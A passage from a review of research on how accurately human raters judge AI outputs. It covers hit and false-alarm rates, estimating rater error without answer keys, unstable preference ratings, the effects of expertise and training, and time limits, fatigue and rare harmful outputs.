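| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Outputs judged correctly if 1% are harmful |
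|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 56% | 1% | 2.5 | 99% |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 95% |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 2.5 | 80% |

The rater with the high threshold has the best overall accuracy but misses almost half of the harmful outputs. A developer that mainly wants to catch harm would prefer the rater with the worst overall accuracy. The developer could also tell the other two to flag more readily, which should be easier than teaching them to recognise harm they can't see.

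A new rater may apply a different threshold from experienced colleagues. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Agreement among the three was 39%, down from 62% in the previous round. The newcomer may have had a low threshold or may have noticed stigma that the others missed, and the only way to tell would be to test the raters on items with known answers.

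In the hotel study, experts also checked 60 passages that raters had marked as errors and found no error in 32 of them. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that raters marked information as false when they couldn't quickly find it in the source text. The experts' findings are good evidence that raters raised too many false alarms, but calculating d′ also requires the hit rate and the number of correct passages that raters left unmarked.

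Measuring d′ takes many gold items, both harmful and harmless. If the 80% hit rate comes from 50 harmful items, d′ could be from about 2.1 to 3.0, even if the false alarm rate is known exactly. With ten harmful items, a rater might well flag all of them, and the formula then gives an infinite d′ unless the analyst applies a correction.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They developed it for patient histories taken by several doctors. The method has four steps:

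1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate the base rate and each rater's hit and false alarm rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In a hypothetical example, raters A, B and C each judge the same 1,000 outputs. A is careful, while B and C flag too many of them. The table groups the outputs by who flagged them.

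| Flagged by | Outputs | Majority vote | Probability of harm, first round | Probability of harm, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 176 | Harmful | 99% | 98% |
| A and one other | 102 | Harmful | 87% | 86% |
| B and C only | 79 | Harmful | 65% | 25% |
| A only | 28 | Acceptable | 25% | 40% |
| B only or C only | 288 | Acceptable | 8% | 3% |
| Nobody | 327 | Acceptable | Under 1% | Under 1% |

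The majority vote labels 357 outputs harmful. Against those labels, A has a hit rate of 78% and a false alarm rate of 4%, while B and C each have a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 22%. B and C look better than A at finding harm only because their answer becomes the label whenever they outvote A.

Step 3 corrects some of this. B and C flagged 79 outputs that A did not. If one of these outputs is harmful, A missed it and the other two caught it. Multiplying the base rate by the probabilities of those three ratings gives 0.357 × 0.22 × 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.058. If the output is acceptable, A was right and the other two raised false alarms, which gives 0.643 × 0.96 × 0.22 × 0.22, or about 0.031. The probability that the output is harmful is 0.058 / (0.058 + 0.031), or 65%.

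In the next round, each of these outputs counts as 65% harmful and 35% acceptable, so the estimated false alarm rates of B and C rise. The probability of harm falls to 56%, then 51%, and eventually settles at about 25%. By then the estimated hit and false alarm rates are close to those used to construct the example, which are 90% and 5% for A, and 80% and 30% for B and C. The method reaches these estimates without any true labels, but it takes many rounds, and Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure".

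*Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes a simpler version that keeps only the most likely label in each round, instead of the fractions. On this table, that version would stop immediately at the majority vote, because "harmful" is still the most likely label at 65%.

A vendor can learn more from these estimates than from agreement between raters. The method gives no weight to a rater whose flags are unrelated to the truth, but it can still use one who flags too readily, because that rater's decisions to accept an output are informative. In a worked example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three raters choose the same label, but the model gives that label only an 11% probability after allowing for the raters' error rates. They also applied the method to judgements about word meaning, with up to 25 raters per sentence.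 It assigned confident labels to most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, but that confidence is the model's estimate and depends on its assumptions.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explicitly states the method's most important assumption, that raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. This assumption fails when raters tend to make the same mistakes. If B and C learned the same wrong rule and always gave identical ratings, the method could fit the data perfectly by estimating that both are always right and that A is wrong in every disagreement. Adding more raters trained on the wrong rule would only strengthen the mistake. This is a serious weakness when measuring raters of AI outputs, because they often share instructions and may believe the same fluent falsehood.

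The method also gives each rater a single error rate, which assumes that the rater is equally reliable on every kind of item. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the method can do worse than majority voting when this assumption is false. In the paper's example, there are two types of item, and one group of raters understands only the first type while another group understands only the second. A team of doctors and lawyers who all rate both medical and legal answers would be close to this example.

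Sometimes the ratings fit two explanations equally well. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how attentive chatbot users are when they choose between answers from two models. Suppose a user picks model A's answer 60% of the time. The user may be fully attentive and A better on 60% of prompts, or A may always be better and the user attentive only a fifth of the time, guessing on the rest. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to establish how often A is really better, so the method again needs some gold items.

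### When there is no single right answer

All these methods work less well when neither of two answers is wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further, arguing that many of the ratings behind RLHF may not record a stable preference. RLHF assumes that raters have preferences about AI outputs, that the rating form captures them, and that combining many ratings recovers them. Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers have worked hard on combining ratings and neglected the other two assumptions.

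Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people answered political questions inconsistently, or changed their choices when only the wording changed. From this they derive four kinds of rating. A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no preference and answers because the form requires it. A rater forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. A measurement artifact comes from a confusing form or a misread answer. A genuine preference persists over time and across wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes, redesign the questions behind constructed preferences and artifacts, and train mainly on genuine preferences.

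Raters in two datasets sometimes gave very different scores to identical or equivalent content. In PRISM, one rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, a rater gave a request for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100, and gave a reworded version of the request a 0. Across the PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points, while 16.7% differed by more than 30.

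Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of 44 repeated PRISM ratings as non-attitudes, but they chose those 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points. The 57% therefore applies to the inconsistent ratings and not to the whole dataset, where about 20% of similar pairs differed by that much. The 20% is also hard to reconcile with the average difference of 23.7 points they report across all similar PRISM pairs. For both figures to be correct, the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by almost 59 points on average, but the 44 identical cases differed by an average of 35.

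Ghafouri and colleagues also find that removing the less consistent raters changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, because consistent raters give higher harm scores. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 will look very consistent, partly because scores that high have little room to vary. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

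Repeat ratings are a fairer test, provided that researchers don't select the inconsistent cases first. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). This rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The 58.6% comes from only 29 comparisons, so it is compatible with guessing. But participants could also choose "about the same", and moving from a slight preference to a tie counts as inconsistent even though it is a small change.

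Ignoring ties, 68% agreement could mean that people had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, so most of the ratings would reflect no real preference. It could equally mean that they leaned towards one answer in every pair and chose it 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 is also 0.68. Every rating would then carry some information, which a reward model that predicts probabilities could learn from. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need the same person to rate the same pair several times.

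People may be no less consistent on questions about values than on other questions. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 people repeated four language tasks after two weeks and gave the same answer 74.2% of the time. The figure was 74.4% for judging whether a text was offensive and 72.6% for judging whether one sentence logically follows from another. The items had caused a lot of disagreement in earlier studies, so answers to ordinary items would probably be more stable. But if people are this inconsistent about logic, inconsistency alone can't show that a rater lacks a preference, because the question may simply be difficult.

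Abercrombie and colleagues suggest interpreting stability and agreement together. If raters disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, they probably have different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. The scheme is sensible, but it failed the paper's own test. Experts labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their labels didn't predict where the items fell in the scheme.

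Some raters differ from one another in stable ways. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* disagreed considerably about similarity of meaning, but were highly consistent when they saw the same pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. A case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also traced disagreement mainly to lasting differences between individuals. Pooled preferences can be stable even when individual ones aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people where advertisements should appear in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split the ratings into random halves. The two halves produced almost the same preferences, with a reliability of at least 0.966.

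The repeat ratings support a narrower claim than Ghafouri and colleagues make. Individual preference ratings are often unstable, especially when the preference is slight, but the evidence doesn't show that most are meaningless. The repeat studies are small, and none tested the workforces that vendors employ. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* evaluates its model only on "much better" ratings, which gives cleaner data but leaves out close calls.

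Vendors can still check raters on questions of taste by showing them some pairs twice to see whether they choose the same answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that this often reveals more about a rater's effort than comparison with an expert does, particularly when opinion is evenly divided and the expert's choice is just one more opinion. But a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass. So would two raters if one always took "helpful" to mean informative and the other always took it to mean comforting.

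## What training and expertise add to accuracy

A cardiologist who rates chatbot answers for the first time can tell whether a dose of lisinopril is safe, but may not know the rule for scoring a correct answer with a cold tone. A generalist who has rated answers for a year may have the opposite problem. "Expertise" can mean knowledge of the field, training in the rating rules, or practice at the task. A vendor has to hire people for field knowledge, but it can teach the rules itself, and raters gain practice if they stay.

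Most experiments compare specialists with crowd workers, who are generalists doing small paid tasks through a website. The two groups usually differ in more than one kind of expertise, and often in pay and effort too, so it may be unclear which difference caused a gap in accuracy.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) provides one of the cleaner comparisons, between crowd workers and professional translators. Both groups scored translations of news texts from a 2020 machine translation competition, using the same scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Each text had ten translations, either from English to German or from Chinese to English. People had produced three of the ten German translations and two of the ten English ones, and machines had produced the rest. The English-to-German translations were scored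 by 276 crowd workers and the Chinese-to-English ones by 70, with six professionals for each language pair.

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the crowd put a machine in first place and one of the two human translations seventh. The average scores for English to German show how the groups differed:

| English to German | Crowd workers | Professionals |
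|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd scored every version higher than the professionals did, but the difference was only 0.15 points for the best human translation and 1.53 points for the worst machine translation. The crowd's scores for all ten versions were within half a point of each other. Generosity alone would have raised every score by a similar amount and kept the order, so in signal detection terms, the crowd had poorer discrimination as well as a different threshold.

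One possible reason comes from the paraphrased translation, which linguists had deliberately given freer wording and different sentence structures. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate, while professionals could see that the paraphrase was correct.

A separate group of professionals marked individual errors and their severity instead of giving each sentence a score. Their ranking of the systems mostly matched the other professionals' ranking. Changing the raters therefore altered the ranking much more than changing the rating method, which suggests that the rankings differed because of the raters' field knowledge.

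Practice could still explain part of the gap, since each professional rated about 7,000 German sentences or short passages, while the average crowd worker rated about 51. Freitag and colleagues also had no independent answer key and treated the professionals' error marks as the standard. Accurate raters would probably rank skilled human translators above 2020 machine translation systems, but that is only an expectation.

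Crowd workers had shown the same leniency in an earlier study of 11 languages, described in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). They gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did and made very few corrections. The suggested explanation is that people who don't know translation miss subtle differences and accept sentences that would be hard to fix.

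### English teachers and short stories

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked people to rate stories of up to 150 words, some written by Reddit users and the rest by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to its prompt. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave the human and GPT-2 stories similar average scores when they saw only one kind at a time, but English teachers scored the human stories higher.

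Teachers know more about writing than crowd workers do, but they also seem to have tried harder. On average, 42% of the crowd's ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. Someone who skims a story can't judge how well its sentences fit together, even if they know English well.

Crowd workers did better when they saw a human story and a machine story for the same prompt side by side, giving the human stories significantly higher scores. Some of their difficulty was therefore in deciding what deserved a 3 or a 4, and a second story gave them a reference point without teaching them anything about literature.

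Teachers didn't find the task easy either. They spent longer on the machine-written stories than on the human-written ones, and agreed with each other less about them.

A later paper, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), repeated the experiment with different English teachers, who also preferred the human stories, though less clearly on grammar. The teachers earned 70 cents a story, compared with 20 cents for the Mechanical Turk workers two years earlier, so the gap between teachers and crowd workers may partly reflect pay. Both papers used GPT-2, and a teacher who could spot its incoherent plots might have much more trouble with a current model.

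### Judging empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) covers a skill that developers often want from chatbots. The study used 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person described a problem and another responded. Each dataset had its own rating form, and the forms contained 21 questions in total, such as whether a reply gave practical advice or would make someone feel understood.

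Three of the paper's authors served as the experts. Two were senior communications professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each gave 1,050 ratings, using the same questions and scales as the crowd workers. People wrote all the replies, so the study tests how well raters judge empathy but doesn't directly measure their accuracy on AI outputs. Kumar and colleagues were mainly interested in language models, which agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd did.

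They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in scores much more than small ones:

| Comparison | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Crowd with the experts' median rating | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

For the crowd, the paper's detailed results range from 0.12 to 0.70, again with a median of 0.33, but its discussion gives the median as 0.20. The individual results support 0.33, so that is the better figure to use.

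Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the other person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowd worker agreed. Another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third that it encouraged them to say more, and a fourth that it showed understanding.

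Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers give people credit for good intentions, while experts judge the text itself. They also acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in effort.

The experts were not clearly right in every sense. In one dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. On six of nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to the recipients' ratings than the experts' were. Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowd workers may both have inflated their scores to be polite. That would raise their agreement as measured by weighted kappa, which falls when one group scores higher than another.

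A developer has to decide what to measure before choosing raters. Communications professors are a good choice for checking whether a chatbot follows recognised practice in emotional support, but they may be worse than ordinary people at predicting whether a user will feel understood.

### Training in the rating rules

Personnel psychologists have long studied how to train managers to rate employees. Their best-tested method, frame-of-reference training, tries to give all raters the same idea of what each score means. According to *Teaching raters to see*, a paper on assessment in health professions education, it has three parts:

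1. Raters compare examples of behaviour at different levels of performance.
2. They rate practice cases and get feedback on their scores.
3. They discuss the reasons for their ratings.

A trainer might show raters a chatbot reply that is partly correct but confusing and that should get a 2 under the instructions. A rater who gave it a 4 for being mostly right would then learn why it should score lower. This can correct a misunderstanding of the scale, but it won't help the rater notice a false claim about heart failure.

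There is strong evidence that frame-of-reference training makes employee ratings more accurate. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) reached this conclusion after combining more than four times as many studies as a 1994 review.

Another approach, behavioural observation training, teaches raters to watch closely and take notes. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* cites the 1994 review's finding that this training improved rating accuracy by 0.77 standard deviations. If accuracy is normally distributed, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 78% of untrained ones. But few studies have tested this approach, and one of them was inconclusive.

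A written guide alone may not be enough. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, specialist search-dog handlers received descriptions of the levels on a rating scale, but at least some of them needed more help. RubricBench's human-written rubrics did help its annotators, but they were specific to each prompt, which probably gives a rater more guidance than a general description of a good answer.

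*Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which tested how well language models comment on people's writing, found that its raters needed training for the task. They read detailed instructions and examples, then took a quiz on stories that experts had already rated. The researchers still discarded and replaced about 360 responses. Because every rater took the training, the study can't show how much the training improved accuracy.

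### A direct test of short training

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) varied the training that raters received. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether a person or a machine had written each of five short texts. Without training, they were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, about chance, when it was the newer GPT-3. They mostly looked at spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 handled well.

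Clark and colleagues then gave new groups of participants one of three kinds of training before the GPT-3 task. Some read instructions on which features to look for and which to ignore. Others practised on three texts and saw the answer and an explanation after each guess. The rest saw pairs of texts and guessed which one the machine wrote, again with feedback. Each kind of training had 390 participants, divided between stories, news articles and recipes.

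The table treats machine-written texts as the ones to flag. The last three columns are calculated from the published results, averaged over the three kinds of text.

| Training | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 0.0 |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 0.1 |
| Practice examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 0.3 |
| Paired comparisons | 53% | 50% | 45% | 0.1 |

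Training with pairs raised the hit rate by about 15 points, but it also raised the false alarm rate by about 10 points, so most of the gain came from raters being more suspicious. Training with practice examples improved discrimination slightly more. It was the only training with a statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, though the effect wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes alone. A d′ of 0.3 is very low compared with the d′ of about 2.5 for a rater with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

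The practice examples raised the share of workers' comments that concerned a text's content from about 25% to 50%. Workers also became more confident, choosing "definitely" for about 65% of their answers, compared with 50% among untrained workers. Their accuracy rose by five percentage points. If a vendor asked its raters whether the training had helped, they would probably overstate the benefit.

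Clark and colleagues tested only a few minutes of training, so their result can't rule out larger gains from longer training. They suggest extended training for qualified raters as an alternative, and mention an earlier study in which trained raters identified GPT-2's writing 71.4% of the time, though that study used different texts and raters.

Training may have helped in the empathy study. Eight freelancers who annotated EPITOME, one of the four datasets, had trained for up to an hour, with feedback on 100 annotations. Their agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.37, 0.51 and 0.70 on the dataset's three questions. The median kappa was 0.26 across the other 18 questions, where crowd workers had little or no recorded training.

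Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that training doesn't close the gap with experts seems too strong. It depends mainly on one of the three questions, whether a reply explored the other person's experiences. The freelancers scored 0.51 on that question, while a typical pair of experts scored 0.76. On the other two questions, the freelancers agreed with the experts' median rating more closely than a typical pair of experts agreed with each other.

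The comparison favours the freelancers somewhat, because the median of three experts' ratings varies less than a single expert's ratings. EPITOME also used different conversations and a three-point scale, so the better results may not be due to training. A fair test would assign raters to training at random and have them all rate the same conversations.

### Practice and familiarity

*Rater training*, a paper in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, found that making repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. Practice is one part of frame-of-reference training, and a study of the training as a whole can't show what practice contributes. The paper tested the parts separately, against a stricter control group than earlier studies had used.

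Experience on a platform is a poor substitute for that sort of practice. When Karpinska and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%, the results were no better than when they required only the approval rate. Clients rarely reject work, and an estimated 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more, so a worker may have 1,000 approved tasks only because nobody checked them.

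Familiarity with AI writing can make a much larger difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to decide whether people or AI had written nonfiction articles. Five often used language models for writing or editing. The other four didn't use them at all, or used them only for other purposes. On the first 60 articles, half of them by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the results were:

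| Raters | AI articles identified (hit rate) | Human articles wrongly flagged (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Five frequent users | 92.7% | 3.3% |
| Four non-experts | 56.7% | 52.5% |

The frequent users' sensitivity (d′) was about 3.3, and the non-experts' was about 0.1. Even so, the non-experts were fairly confident, at 4.03 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.39 for the frequent users. The non-experts treated unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and expected people to write more grammatically than machines. The frequent users knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and that people make more grammatical mistakes.

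Nobody trained the frequent users or told them which answers were right, but their everyday work may have given them equivalent feedback. A copywriter who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows that AI wrote it, and so sees thousands of correctly labelled examples a year.

Russell and colleagues found one person who was nearly perfect, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds, all of whom did well. Recruiting by background makes the result more convincing than if they had tested a large crowd and reported its five best scores. Nine people is still a small sample, and the frequent users' work as writers and editors may have sharpened their judgement independently of their experience with AI.

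The skill didn't always transfer to newer models. Four of the five did well on articles by o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. The fifth had identified 86.7% of GPT-4o's articles but identified only 16.7% of o1-pro's, and none after the researchers had the model disguise its style. This person had relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. A vendor that tested its raters only on an older model would miss this kind of decline.

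Spotting AI authorship is also a different task from spotting errors. An AI-written article can be accurate throughout, and noticing the word "crucial" doesn't help a reader tell whether a dose is wrong. Raters of chatbot answers already know that a machine wrote them. The 92.7% hit rate is good evidence that people can learn to recognise a model's style, but it doesn't measure how many false claims they would catch.

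### Where generalists keep up and specialists disagree

Generalists are best at judging qualities that any attentive reader can see. On four of the 21 questions in the empathy study, crowd workers agreed with the experts' median rating at least as closely as a typical pair of experts agreed with each other. The four questions asked whether a reply was easy to understand, was relevant, expressed warmth, and communicated an understanding of the person's feelings. The trained freelancers answered the last two, which are EPITOME questions.

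Matching the experts is an easy standard to meet on some of these measures. For ease of understanding, agreement between two experts was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.11), perhaps because nearly all the replies were clear and so got similar scores.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a study that recommended using experts to judge whether a text is useful and avoids repetition. The study considered crowd workers suitable for judging other qualities if researchers interpreted the results carefully. Google's instruction that raters given an unfamiliar prompt rate only the parts they understand is therefore easier to defend for style than for usefulness.

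Generalists also vary widely in ability. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowd workers marked errors in machine-written text. Of the 230 people who tried a qualifying task, only 50 were invited to do the main work. An average across crowd workers can hide a minority who are good at the job.

Specialists also differ from one another, especially in severity. Six professionals marked errors in Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English translations. The strictest gave an average penalty 79% higher than the most lenient, even though each rated a similar amount of work from every system. If one system's translations had gone mostly to the strictest rater, it would have scored worse even if its translations were just as good. Freitag and colleagues recommend using the same raters for every system where possible.

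Doctors disagree in a similar way when they assess trainees. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing clinical skills in medical education, reports that supervisors who watch the same meeting with a patient rate it differently, whichever rating form they use. They notice different things, and their standards come from their own training and practice. Excellent and very poor performances are fairly easy to identify, but borderline ones aren't. Training the supervisors reduces these differences but doesn't remove them.

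The empathy experts agreed well about things they could point to in the text. Their median kappa was 0.77 for whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.76 for whether it explored the other person's experiences, but only 0.43 for whether the supporter had demonstrated understanding. Hiring better-qualified raters won't resolve disagreement over a vague question, and a developer may gain more from rewriting the question.

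### When less accurate raters join

Less accurate newcomers lower a workforce's average, and the effect on misses can be large. Suppose that 100 raters each have an 80% hit rate, and a vendor hires 200 more with a 60% hit rate. If everyone rates equally many outputs, and harmful outputs are spread evenly among them, the new average is

(100 × 80% + 200 × 60%) / 300 ≈ 67%

In this invented example, the number of harmful outputs that raters miss rises from 200 to 333 per 1,000. The same calculation works for any mix of raters. If each newcomer also rated twice as many outputs as an experienced colleague, the average hit rate would fall from 67% to 64%, and raters would miss 360 per 1,000.

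Training that raised the newcomers' hit rate to 70% would reduce misses to 267 if everyone did the same amount of work. The vendor would also have to check false alarms, as Clark and colleagues' results show. If the newcomers started with a 5% false alarm rate and reached a 70% hit rate only by becoming more suspicious, they would wrongly flag about 85 of every 1,000 acceptable outputs, up from 50.

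## Time limits, long sessions and rare harmful outputs

A rater who knows the subject and the rating rules can still accept a wrong answer because time was running out, because it was late in a long shift, or because almost every earlier answer had been fine. These causes often occur together when a vendor has a lot of outputs to rate, but they need different remedies. Researchers have studied the effect of rarity on detection much more thoroughly than the effects of time limits or fatigue, mostly by asking people to find things in pictures.

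### Less time for each item

When raters have a shorter time limit, they mainly cut optional work, such as looking up a source or running code, because they still have to read the answers and fill in the form.

Suppose a rater needs three minutes to read two answers and another minute to fill in the form. The answers contain eight factual claims, one of them false, and each claim takes a minute to check. With a ten-minute limit, the rater can check six claims and, choosing at random, has a 75% chance of checking the false one. With a five-minute limit, the rater can check only one claim, and the chance falls to 12.5%. An experienced rater would do better by checking the most suspicious claim first, but halving the time limit still cuts the number of checks by five-sixths.

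A developer may not notice the change, because a rater can enter a score and write a plausible explanation without having looked anything up.

People who supervise AI agents also seem to skip the work needed to find hidden defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would reveal the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who found such a defect tended to have spent longer on the task. The two papers may describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Finding the defect could also have caused the extra time, since people who notice a problem usually stay to investigate it.

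Showing that a time limit causes errors would require randomly assigning different limits to people doing the same ratings. No one seems to have published such an experiment with raters of language-model outputs.

*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) limited how long crowd workers could view the photographs they classified. Accuracy varied with the limit, and workers who saw each image for one second did about as well as workers with no limit. But the workers with no limit labelled a different set of images, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove the groups were equally accurate. Nobody can check a paragraph about heart failure in one second, though that may be long enough to recognise an animal.

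In *QuALITY* (2021), a reading comprehension test with long texts, annotators answered multiple-choice questions about an article under a time limit. They got 48.2% right on one set, where guessing would give 25%. They got 83.8% right on catch questions included to detect guessing, so most of them were trying. Accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they got better at searching for answers.

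Practice can therefore partly make up for having less time. Raters of AI outputs may gain less from it, because readers answering a comprehension question know what to look for, while a rater checking for errors doesn't know which sentence contains one, or whether any does.

Comparing fast raters with slow ones is a poorer way to learn how hurrying affects accuracy than running an experiment. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), crowd workers answered 52 questions about each video. The correlation between a worker's time and their hit rate was 0.227, so time accounted for only about 5% of the variation in hit rate between workers. Time had almost no correlation (0.036) with the share of a worker's positive answers that were correct. These correlations could be weak even if everyone did worse when hurried, because the fast workers may have included both skilled people and people who barely looked.

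*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI-written stories, had a similar problem. Seven undergraduates each compared 60 pairs of stories, making six choices per pair. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest, an English major and professional reader, would have needed to read about 500 words a minute even if the six choices took no time.

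The researchers kept this person's ratings because the pace was steady and removing the ratings changed the overall results by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as removing some of the slower readers. This is weak evidence that the ratings were good. The seven readers together preferred the story from the reasoning model, the type under study, 55.2% of the time, and removing someone who had chosen at random would typically change that figure by only about one point.

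### Pay for each item

Payment per item rewards speed even without a timer. The seven story readers each received $100 for all 60 pairs. At their median speeds, the fastest earned about $56 an hour and the slowest about $14.

*Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) reports two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring, in which workers who were paid more also believed their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than those paid less.

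The pay structure mattered more. A quota scheme, which pays for completing a set amount of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent rate per piece. Mason and Watts's experiments predate chatbots and used simple online tasks, so the result may not apply to a specialist who earns $100 an hour. But the experiments suggest that a vendor can't assume higher pay per item will produce more careful ratings.

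### Long sessions

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research finding that people monitoring for a rare signal are less likely to detect it as it gets rarer and the watch gets longer. Psychologists call the decline over a long watch the vigilance decrement.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. A chatbot's answer also stays on the screen, so a rater whose attention lapses can reread the paragraph, provided that they notice the lapse and have time left.

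Attention still seems to matter when the target stays in view. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people who were more vigilant were better at finding targets that appeared in only 10% of searches. Vigilance, visual working memory, accuracy on an ordinary search, speed at shifting attention, and introversion together accounted for more than half of the variation between people. These correlations compare different people, so they don't measure how much any one person declines during a shift.

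Few annotation projects publish measurements taken over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three annotators labelled batches of tweets, and the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The annotators sped up most between the first and second batches, while kappa stayed stable. Kappa fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after they had stopped speeding up. The early increase in speed therefore probably came from practice rather than carelessness.

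All three annotators also gave longer runs of identical labels as they worked. A tired annotator might repeat the previous label out of habit, but the runs would also lengthen if similar tweets were next to each other. Without gold items in every batch, neither the runs nor the lower kappa can show that accuracy fell.

Raters' own reports of fatigue are also inconclusive. Four of the seven story readers reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their answers and two said "maybe". The readers had a week to do about five hours of work, so their experience is weak evidence about full-time shifts.

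Raters' labels also don't always reflect how they feel. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers, one annotator felt they were growing more annoyed as the labelling continued, but the share of items they labelled annoying showed no overall change.

A better test would randomly assign shift lengths and give raters equally difficult gold items at the start and end of each shift. No such study of people who rate language-model outputs seems to exist.

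### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew attention to it with a simulated baggage check. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

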